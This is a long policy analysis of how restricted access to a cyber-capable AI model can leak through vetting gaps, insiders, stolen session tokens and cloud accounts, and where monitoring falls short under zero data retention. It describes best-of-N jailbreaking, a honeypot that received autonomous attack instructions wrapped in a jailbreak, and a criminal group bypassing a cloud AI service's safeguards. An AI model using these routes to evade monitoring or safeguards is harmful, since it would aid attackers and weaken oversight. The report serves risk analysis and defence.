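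| Attackers admitted, out of 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Defenders refused, out of 9,900 | 495 | 1,980 |

With the lighter check, 99.9% of approved applicants are genuine defenders, but so are 85% of those refused. The stricter check keeps out eight more attackers but also refuses 1,485 more defenders, or about 186 per attacker. It is worth adopting only if the average admitted attacker would do more harm than 186 defenders would prevent with the model. That could easily be true for a tier that allows exploit development, but it is less likely for one whose safeguards still block most offensive work. This is a good reason to require more proof for higher tiers, as both companies do.

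A customer pool that is 99.9% genuine can still be dangerous. In the earlier example, ten state-backed attackers could cause more extra harm than 900 low-skill ones. An admitted attacker could also pass access to others, since verified accounts are bought and sold.

If a developer hand-picks 200 organisations, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being malicious, and applies the lighter check, it has about a 2% chance of admitting any attackers. But more than 9,000 defenders who would have passed the lighter check in the larger programme go without access.

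The table is also based on one application per attacker, but Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 41% chance of getting in. Reviewers may recognise a returning applicant, which would lower that figure, but the attacker can also return with better evidence or a different company.

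Some attackers are more likely to pass vetting than others. A low-skill criminal may struggle to create a convincing company, while an intelligence service can employ certified testers and wait for years. The attackers most likely to pass are also the ones who could do the most damage with the model. Some honest defenders will find the same requirements harder to meet. A ten-month-old testing firm with no accreditation or published findings would fall short of Anthropic's Red Team list however good its staff were, while a patient attacker could buy a company registered years ago. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

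## What do contracts and monitoring add once a customer is in?

After approving a customer, a developer relies on a contract to set limits and on monitoring to notice when someone breaks them. The contract gives an honest organisation good reasons to control its own staff, but it does little to restrain a thief or a shell company. Monitoring can catch both if somebody keeps records and acts on the alerts. But many of the businesses most likely to pass vetting, such as banks, are also the ones that least want an AI company to keep their data.

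### The clauses and what each can do

By default, Anthropic lets organisations in its Cyber Verification Program work only on their own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, and physical damage. These bans won't deter extortionists, but they let Anthropic remove a customer without having to prove a crime.

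Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ban resale without Anthropic's approval and make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, so a customer has to answer for what a subcontractor does with the customer's login. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also bars customers from leasing out accounts or buying, selling or transferring API keys, and makes them liable for companies in the same group that use their account. Anthropic tells outside penetration testers to apply in their own name instead of working under a client's approval.

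Anthropic requires a firm that wants to run a managed service, in which the firm's staff use the model on clients' systems, to confirm six security commitments in addition to the usual security attestations. The firm must also name a company officer who signs off, which gives at least one senior person a reason to check that the commitments are true.

Anthropic's standard terms give it weak audit rights. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service, but a dishonest customer can lie, and the terms don't give Anthropic a right to inspect a customer's systems. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, members of restricted programmes may have to accept further terms, which could include stronger audit rights.

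Suspension is the provider's most useful power. Anthropic can suspend an account as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, but it must give the customer 30 days to fix a breach before terminating the contract. OpenAI can suspend without notice when reasonably necessary. Neither company needs a court order to suspend access, because the model runs on the provider's servers. But suspension only stops future use, and an attacker keeps any exploits the model has already written.

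Anthropic's terms cap a customer's liability for an ordinary breach at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer that spent $200,000 would owe Anthropic at most $200,000. The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover legal claims against someone else. If a hospital sued Anthropic because an approved customer had used Claude to attack it, the customer would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The indemnity clause refers to use by the customer or its users, so it may not cover a thief who uses a stolen account. OpenAI's agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

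An established security company that breaks its contract has far more to lose than its fees. It could be removed from the programme and left without a tool that its competitors have, and its clients would want to know why. A contract does little to deter a shell company, which has no assets or reputation to lose, or a thief, who never signed one. It may not deter an employee who breaks the rules either, but it gives the employer a reason to watch its staff. Contracts thus lower the chance of a leak mainly by making honest customers more careful.

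WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI, a very large customer, from the Claude API for breaking its terms. This shows that Anthropic is willing to enforce its terms, but not that it can detect misuse such as hacking, because the dispute was about a competitor's use of Claude. Similar disputes may never become public, because both companies' contracts send most of them to arbitration, which is usually private.

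Contract terms can also hinder defenders. The first Glasswing agreements restricted what partners could disclose. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed those restrictions in May 2026.

### Why monitoring needs stored records

A program that checks each request separately will miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps, like the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The pattern is obvious only if someone can see the requests together. Stolen logins are also hard to detect from single requests, since the sign of theft is often a change in the customer's usual behavior.

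Early detection could greatly reduce the harm. The earlier formula assumed that an attacker who obtained the restricted model kept it all year. If harm built up evenly and the developer permanently shut the attacker out after an average of 20 days, the attacker would do only about 5% of the extra harm. In the worked example, the total for state-backed attackers would fall from 360 to about 20. The true reduction would probably be smaller, because an attacker could spend the first few days collecting exploits and use them for months.

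### How business privacy gets in the way

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs, but automated systems can still check each request as it passes through. Many regulated businesses want zero data retention because strict rules govern who may see the material they handle, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

Cloud platforms complicate monitoring because the company that approved a customer may not be the one that can see what the customer does. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon hosts Claude, and Anthropic by default can't see the prompts. OpenAI also can't see the prompts of customers who use its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

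Microsoft does its own monitoring on Azure. Algorithms look for signs of abuse, AI models review a sample of suspicious prompts and answers, and Microsoft staff look at some of them when necessary. If a customer is approved for "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft doesn't store their prompts and answers for this monitoring or have staff review them, which removes the record a person would need to investigate a pattern of abuse. Microsoft may still run automated checks as requests come in. If these checks reveal severe or repeated abuse, it can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review.

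As of June 2026, Microsoft offered this option only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and said that some advanced models might have stricter criteria. The same customers can apply to turn the content filters partly or fully off. A customer approved for both would have fewer blocks and no human reviewer.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its exceptions

Anthropic adopted a stricter rule on 9 June 2026. It requires 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for Mythos models and the Fable models built on them, on every platform, even for customers it had previously promised zero retention. Automated systems review the data. A small group of approved staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps, so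 the rule mainly affected businesses.

Thirty days of stored data is enough to reveal a burst of activity, but not an attacker who works very slowly. If someone spread an operation evenly over 90 days, the stored data would cover at most a third of it at any time, unless an early request was flagged and Anthropic kept the data for longer.

The strict form of the rule lasted less than three months. On 19 August, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic backed away from its rule after businesses complained that they couldn't use its best models with sensitive information (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). A developer may struggle to keep a safeguard that deters customers when its main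 competitor doesn't require it.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Members of the Cyber Verification Program who have this exemption can also use the programme's other models, including Mythos 5.2, without retention for internal work. Live classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. Anthropic still requires retention for security products that members build on its models for their own customers.

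Amazon Bedrock couldn't support human review of automated flags, which the programme requires by default. In October, Anthropic therefore admitted only the Bedrock customers who were exempt from retention, the group with the least monitoring.

### Letting customers watch themselves

Anthropic's long-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of activity for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags go straight to the customer and that no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic planned a phased rollout in the autumn, but at the start of December it still described EFS as not generally available.

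EFS should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login has been stolen wants to know at once, and its staff can recognise unusual work more easily than Anthropic. But the customer has to find people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The design is much weaker if the customer is the attacker, or if a dishonest employee handles the alerts, because the warning then goes to the wrong person.

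OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, handles this better as described. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that also looks for patterns across interactions without showing the content to OpenAI staff. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal. Anthropic's announcement describes no comparable signal to its own staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI hadn't published the technical details when it announced the system in August, so outsiders couldn't check whether it worked.

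Whether approved customers end up less watched than the public depends on their retention terms. The table compares the arrangements for Anthropic's models.

| Customer | Where prompts and answers are kept | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public using a Claude app | With Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Approved organisation on default terms | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
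| Approved organisation exempt from retention | Nowhere | Nobody, after the request has passed |
| Approved organisation using all of EFS's privacy options | In the customer's own cloud | The customer |

On default terms, Anthropic can monitor an approved organisation about as closely as a member of the public, and it knows more about who the organisation is. But an exempt organisation has weaker safeguards and no stored record, so Anthropic can see less of that organisation's use of Mythos 5.2 than of an ordinary subscriber's use of Fable 5.2.

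Stolen accounts make that harder to justify, though it might be reasonable if the only concern were the customer's own intentions, since a regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. Anthropic gave the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as a reason for storing data, and an account with few blocks and no logs at the provider is especially useful to a thief. Live checks may not make up for the missing logs. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor trusted partners' use of Mythos Preview, but not to block their requests.

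### Limits that don't rely on promises

Some controls work even if a customer or intruder ignores the contract. Phishing-resistant login uses a security key or passkey that responds only to the genuine website, so an attacker can't capture a usable login with a fake one. It won't stop malware on a computer where an employee has already logged in, or an employee who intends to misuse the model. Programs can't use a security key in the same way, so Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, which gives them short-lived credentials instead of a permanent secret.

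Anthropic also enforces its limits of 75 and 25 users automatically. On its developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access to all its workspaces until it removes someone. The limits reduce the number of people who could leak access, but not how much each can do, since one person can run many automated sessions. Spending limits on individual plans are little barrier either. In October, Max subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos 5.1 and Fable combined, then buy credits to keep using them.

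Products that return only a finding or a patch, such as Anthropic's Claude Security, still limit what an attacker can do after breaking into a customer's account. The scanner provides each flaw's type and severity and a confidence rating, but using it doesn't give access to Mythos anywhere else. For interactive patching, the customer must use the models it already has. In the earlier formula, this lowers D for the intruder.

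D doesn't fall to zero, because the rule that customers scan only their own code may be hard to enforce for open-source software. An attacker could copy a widely used program into a private repository, scan it, and use another model to write exploits for any flaws the scan finds. A managed service is safer in this respect because the security firm's staff run the model and review everything before the client sees it.

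These limits also exclude legitimate offensive work, such as penetration tests that need a working exploit. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let users prompt it.

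## How do insiders and partners misuse or leak restricted tools?

A developer approves an organisation, but the people who use the model are its employees and contractors. Anthropic can verify that a bank is real without learning which of its staff are in debt, angry with their manager or secretly working for someone else. It relies mostly on the bank's own background checks to screen for these risks. Insiders include contractors, one of whom was involved in the unauthorised access to Mythos. Access restrictions don't stop insiders, because q, the chance that an attacker obtains the restricted model, is already 1 for anyone with a working login.

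### How small risks add up

Suppose that each person with access has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of misusing it or passing it on. The rate is invented, since nobody appears to have measured the real one. An organisation with 75 users, the limit on Anthropic's Red Team tier, then has about a 0.75% chance of an incident in a year, which its security manager might reasonably accept. But 200 such organisations have 15,000 users between them, and the chance of at least one incident somewhere is

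1 − (1 − 0.0001)^15,000 ≈ 78%

With 25 users each, the limit on Anthropic's highest tier, 5,000 people have access and the chance falls to 39%. Over three years, it rises to 78%.

| Yearly chance per person | 200 organisations, 25 users each | 200 organisations, 75 users each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 14% |

The answer depends heavily on the rate, so the table doesn't establish how likely a leak is. It does show that a programme can be likely to leak even if each member's own risk is small. The formula also assumes that people act independently. If insiders conspire with colleagues, incidents come in groups, so a year with no incidents is more likely, but a bad year is worse.

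Incidents also differ in how many attackers they enable. An employee who uses the model for a private extortion scheme adds one attacker, but one who sells to a broker may supply many.

### Insiders whom courts have convicted

Three Americans who carried out ransomware attacks in 2023 had jobs helping victims of such attacks. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. Angelo Martino also worked at DigitalMint. The three used BlackCat, ransomware that a criminal group supplied in return for 20% of any ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in spring 2026.

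Martino received a 70-month prison sentence in July. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, BlackCat's operators had paid him for the confidential negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients so they could demand as much as each victim would pay.

Anthropic's Defense Access tier is meant for incident response, among other uses, and a firm like these could plausibly have qualified. A background check might not have helped, since it looks for past offences and Martino's employer hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. But the three men got their ransomware from a gang, and the Justice Department doesn't describe them using their employers' hacking tools against anyone. The case is good evidence that trained defenders sometimes become attackers, but weaker evidence that they would risk doing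 so with a tool their employer or its supplier could monitor.

The case of Peter Williams is closer to a leak of a restricted model. Williams was general manager of a US defence contractor that made hacking software and sold it only to the US government and selected allies. Over three years he stole eight components for exploits and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his contracts with the broker included follow-on support, and his employer lost $35 million. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, identifies the employer as L3Harris Trenchant and the broker as Operation Zero. Williams had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he had presumably passed stricter checks than any AI company runs on its customers'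 staff.

The broker then sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, reported that iPhone hacking tools probably designed by L3Harris had also reached Russian government spies and Chinese cybercriminals. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that nobody has established how that toolkit leaked, so the leak can't be attributed to Williams.

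Operation Zero says it sells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. A leak to such a broker would raise q most for state-backed attackers. In the earlier worked example, these attackers caused most of the damage that remained under restriction.

Some employers don't know whom they have hired. From about 2021 to October 2024, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies, using the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how employers sent laptops to homes in the United States, where accomplices attached devices that let the workers operate them from abroad. Someone overseas used one of these laptops to take export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that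 develops AI-powered equipment. In a separate case, an Arizona woman named Chapman helped such workers get jobs at 309 US companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*.

This trick would defeat some controls on restricted models. A company laptop in an accomplice's spare room would appear to satisfy Anthropic's rule about company-controlled devices. A physical security key might not stop it either, because the accomplice could plug it in and touch it. Still, the schemes' main purpose was to earn wages for North Korea, and the Justice Department mentions no worker who had access to an employer's hacking tools.

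These cases don't establish the rate that the calculation needs, because prosecutors can count only the insiders they catch, and there is no count of people who had similar access and didn't misuse it. The cases do show that the risk extends beyond junior staff and that a theft can go on for years.

### How earlier restricted security tools leaked

Microsoft has run something like an invitation-only group for much longer than any AI company. Its Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security firms early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can prepare protections for their customers. In March 2012, code demonstrating an attack on a newly patched Windows flaw appeared in public. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, which pointed to a leak from within the programme.

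Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) said the company had given partners the vulnerability details under a strict non-disclosure agreement. By May, Microsoft had found that one partner, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken the agreement. Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, announced that Microsoft had removed the firm and strengthened its controls. The agreement gave Microsoft grounds to expel the firm, but the code was already public by then.

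Thirteen years later, Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked again. According to ProPublica, Chinese hackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, by 7 July 2025, a day before the company released a patch. OODA Loop's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* reports that the attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, and that it is unclear how they learned of the flaws. The timing fits a leak, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves.

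Microsoft still restricted the early warnings it gives participants in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, a group that would include China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that those firms now get a written description of each flaw but no demonstration code. A partner that passes on a flaw because its own law demands it may have no dishonest employees, so background checks would not prevent this kind of leak. Anthropic's practice of asking whether a government could compel access addresses it more directly.

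Brute Ratel, a tool that security firms use to simulate attacks, had a vetting process much like those for the AI tiers. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, checked each buyer's business and work history, required a company email address, and took payment only by bank wire. Attackers got past these checks by using fake US companies and by buying licences from customers' disgruntled employees and other insiders, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*. SOCRadar reported that Nayak said a customer's employee had leaked the licence used in one group's attacks, and that he revoked it.

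A worse leak followed in September 2022, when someone uploaded a working copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site. A Russian-speaking group removed the need for an activation key, and criminals were soon sharing the cracked version on at least five large forums. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) says the uploader is unknown and rejects Nayak's accusation against another security firm, so it is unclear whether a customer leaked the tool.

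The leak seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Sophos' *The Phantom Menace* found that criminal use of Brute Ratel remained rare, although sellers offered a recent version for $4,000. Criminals already had a good substitute in Cobalt Strike, an older attack-simulation tool. Illegal copies of it were among the most widely used tools in ransomware attacks. In the earlier formula, q rose sharply, but D, the tool's advantage over the substitute, may have been small.

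Cobalt Strike is the best evidence on whether enforcement can reverse a leak. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes a legal and technical campaign against illegal copies, which Cobalt Strike's maker, Fortra, joined Microsoft and a health-industry security group in launching in April 2023. About two years later, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80%. By then, the campaign had seized more than 200 internet domains. In a July 2024 operation, police also flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them.

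Fortra has a commercial interest in that figure, and criminals may have become better at hiding their copies. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* provides a partial check. Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the offensive security tools that the company detected in 2025, but its share had declined while rivals such as RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell had grown. Fortra counted copies and Recorded Future measured a share, so the two findings are compatible. The rivals' growth suggests that criminals switched tools, but Recorded Future was also detecting more tools than before, which alone would lower Cobalt Strike's share.

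Even a real 80% fall in copies could therefore overstate the harm prevented. If criminals replaced half of the lost copies with an equally effective rival, they would have only 40% fewer working tools.

### What a developer can take back

SC Media reported that Nayak could revoke a leaked licence only until the cracked version removed the licence check. After that, anyone with a copy could keep running it. An employee who shares a login to Mythos 5.2 gives away much less, because Anthropic can cut off everyone using that login at once, without anyone having to track down copies in 27 countries.

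A restricted model would probably spread less widely after a leak than Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike did. Thousands of low-skill criminals can get a cracked program for free, but if even a few dozen people used a leaked login, the developer would have a good chance of noticing the burst of strange activity.

A careful insider is harder to catch than a thief. A thief on another continent may work at odd hours and make unusual requests, but a penetration tester who wants an exploit to sell can word the request exactly as they would for a client. If the tester went unnoticed for six months, about half of the extra harm expected over a year would still occur, compared with 5% in the earlier 20-day example.

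Closing the account also doesn't recall exploits that the insider has already saved, and Williams sold exploit components, not a login to a service. The remedy is to patch the flaw, which makes the exploit useless on every system that has the patch. If the developer has stored the insider's conversations, it can see which flaws the model found and warn the makers of the software. It can't do that for a customer with zero data retention, so the privacy exemptions make it harder to respond to an insider as well as to spot one.

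### When the approved organisation does the harm

Sometimes the organisation itself intends the harm. In June 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to attack other computer systems, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. People will disagree about whether this is misuse, since American officials would presumably call it national defence and a foreign ministry whose network the agency broke into would not. Either way, vetting can't prevent it, because the developer has approved the user.

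Restricted access allows about as much harm by an approved agency as an unrestricted release would. It may allow more than a public release with safeguards would, because the agency gets the model's full uplift rather than only what the safeguards fail to block. But this assumes the agency would otherwise have to use the public version, and a powerful government could probably negotiate a special version under either policy.

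Restricted access can also concentrate power. An intelligence agency gains more from a model its targets don't have, because they can't use it to find and fix their own flaws first. An agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own operations also leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed. The Williams case shows that tools made for trusted governments can end up with hostile ones. The US government can also influence who else gets access, since it takes part in the reviews for Anthropic's highest tier.

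*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. This is a serious objection to treating restricted access as a safety measure in itself. A rule that applied only when a model went on public sale would not have covered Mythos Preview.

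A supporter of restricted access could reply that no release policy would stop an agency like the NSA, which has the money and staff to build its own tools. Public release would give the same capability to rival agencies and criminals without taking anything away from the NSA. Controlling governments is the job of courts and legislatures, and a software company is badly placed to do it.

That reply is a persuasive case against public release, but it doesn't answer Toh, because it concedes that something besides the list of approved customers has to limit what those customers do. Courts and legislators can't do much about operations kept secret from them. A developer can suspend a private company's account under its contract. Doing the same to the US government would be much harder, as the shutdown of Anthropic's own models in June suggests.

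## How do outsiders get in through stolen keys and cloud accounts?

Outsiders usually get into a hosted model by using someone else's access, such as an employee's login, a company's API key or a contractor's account. Criminals steal access to ordinary AI models on a large scale, mostly to avoid paying for it. There is much less evidence about restricted models, but in the best-known case a group of enthusiasts reportedly got into one on the day Anthropic announced it.

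### The Mythos Preview incident

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview regularly since its announcement two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't show when they got in or what they had done since.

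The unnamed person said the group belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group then guessed where the model was located. Details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor, helped them guess. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls the techniques ordinary and well known.

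Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems, and it didn't confirm the method, the dates or the contractor's role. Infinum's *The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached* overstates this by saying that Anthropic confirmed the reports.

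The group told Bloomberg that it got in on 7 April, the day of the Glasswing announcement, according to Tech Brew (2026). It is unknown when the group's access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, so the usual figure of two weeks is a minimum.

Nobody has reported any harmful use. The same unnamed person said the group stuck to harmless tasks such as building simple websites, but that person feared reprisal and had good reason to play the matter down. Anthropic may have logs that could confirm or refute this, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings. Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that other unreleased models were exposed too, and in late May App Developer Magazine wrote that the final facts were still unclear. Infinum points out that Anthropic, as a private company, was not subject to the US rule that gives listed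 companies four business days to disclose a serious cybersecurity incident.

The Discord group that got in had a member at a contractor. An intelligence service could recruit or hack a contractor's employee more easily than a chat group could, so the incident should raise anyone's estimate of q for state-backed attackers. We can't calculate q from it, because nobody knows how many other groups tried and failed. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, concluded that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, but that doesn't follow, because another intruder might not have someone at a contractor.

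The vendor was working for Anthropic and, as far as the reports show, was not one of the approved Glasswing organisations. Cutting the list of partners from 50 to ten or vetting customers better would therefore not have closed this route. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. Some defenders were still waiting for access, and Tech Brew noted that the Discord group had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

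### How thieves take over AI accounts

Security researchers call the theft of access to someone else's AI model "LLMjacking" (LLM stands for large language model). Many thefts begin with an infostealer, a type of malware that copies saved logins from an infected computer. It can also copy session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in. A thief with a working token doesn't need the password or the security key, because the website treats the thief as already logged in.

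Okta (2026), which sells login security, examined a batch of stolen data that criminals gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 of these computers (about 7%), and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 24 working API keys for other AI services, including OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

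Most of the infected machines did hold AI-related tokens, as Okta says, but this makes the problem look bigger than it is because most of those tokens were for Google accounts. A Google token opens someone's email as well as Gemini, so the thief may have had no interest in AI. The Anthropic figures are a better guide, but they come from one free sample, and Okta doesn't say that any of the tokens led to a restricted model.

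The losses can be large. Okta describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits because of one stolen API key, and a software architect who received an unexpected bill for $25,000. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that a third victim's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained the fraud. These amounts measure what the victims paid for computing, not the harm done with the model. Most of the use may have been ordinary, since many buyers want only a cheap chatbot or coding assistant.

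Thieves can also reach AI models through a company's cloud account, because the large cloud platforms sell access to the models alongside storage and computing. Wiz, a cloud security firm, describes an attacker who stole cloud credentials through an unpatched web application and used them to try to reach Claude models. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of the cloud compromises it covers from the second half of 2025 to stolen identities.

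This route matters for restricted models because some approved organisations use these models through a cloud platform, including the Amazon Bedrock customers that Anthropic had exempted from data retention.

The best-documented criminal group is one Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using stolen customer keys for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, to produce prohibited content. It sued in December and, in February 2025, named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected credentials that customers had left exposed online, bypassed the service's safeguards and resold access to people who made non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. A US court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys it found, but a group like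 this can keep collecting new ones.

### Stolen models in real attacks

Some thieves use the model for hacking. In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that one group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an automated attack. The model was supposed to look for new targets, break into them, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The honeypot didn't carry out any of this.

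It received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most were scans, attempts to use stolen API keys or searches for exposed settings. The count indicates how many people or machines are looking for free access, not how many attacks succeed. On 12 June, Sysdig (2026), another cloud security firm, saw a real attacker use an exposed model to direct a hacking tool.

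Besides using theft, the group in Symantec's case wrapped its instructions in a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safeguards, in case it was dealing with a commercial model. The safeguards on an ordinary account still apply to someone who steals it, but someone who steals an approved account also gets the owner's exemptions and wouldn't need a jailbreak for much of this work.

Using a stolen account also hides the attacker. The provider sees a paying customer and may ban the victim. Kirk notes that investigators find it much harder to trace an attack to its source.

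### What the prices suggest

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that demand for stolen AI accounts rose sharply in 2026. The September edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers accounts for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that average prices on criminal marketplaces more than doubled during the year. Some infostealers now also look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys.

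Prices for stolen accounts could rise because more people want them or because better security has made them scarce. Figures from Kasada (2026), which sells protection against bots, suggest that demand is the cause. On the criminal markets it watches, sales of paid AI accounts rose from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply hardly changed. A jump that large could partly reflect one big new seller, so the increase itself is more believable than its exact size.

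These are prices for ordinary accounts, and no comparable figures seem to exist for restricted ones. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for the public Fable 5.2, so a thief who only wants free computing has no reason to prefer Mythos. A stolen Mythos login is worth more only to buyers who want the abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public. Those buyers are more likely to be organised criminals or governments, and they may pay someone to target a particular employee instead of waiting for a suitable login to appear in stolen data.

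Thieves could still steal a login to a restricted model by accident. Suppose infostealers infect one in 1,000 of the computers used to access the model each year, a rate invented for illustration. The programme in the previous section, with 200 organisations and 5,000 to 15,000 users, would then have five to 15 infections a year. The thief might sell the login as an ordinary Claude account without realising that it gives access to the restricted model. A restricted programme has far fewer keys to steal than a public service, but each one is worth more to the people who could do the most damage with it.

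### Every supplier adds a way in

Approved organisations' suppliers may also have access. If a bank lets an outside firm run its cloud systems, that firm's staff could reach whatever the bank's account can reach. The earlier example used an invented 0.5% chance of a determined attacker breaking into each approved organisation. This table adds two suppliers for each organisation and gives each supplier the same chance of being broken into.

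| Approved organisations | q without suppliers | q with two suppliers each | q with suppliers, if each is ten times harder to break into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 53% | 7% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% | 26% |

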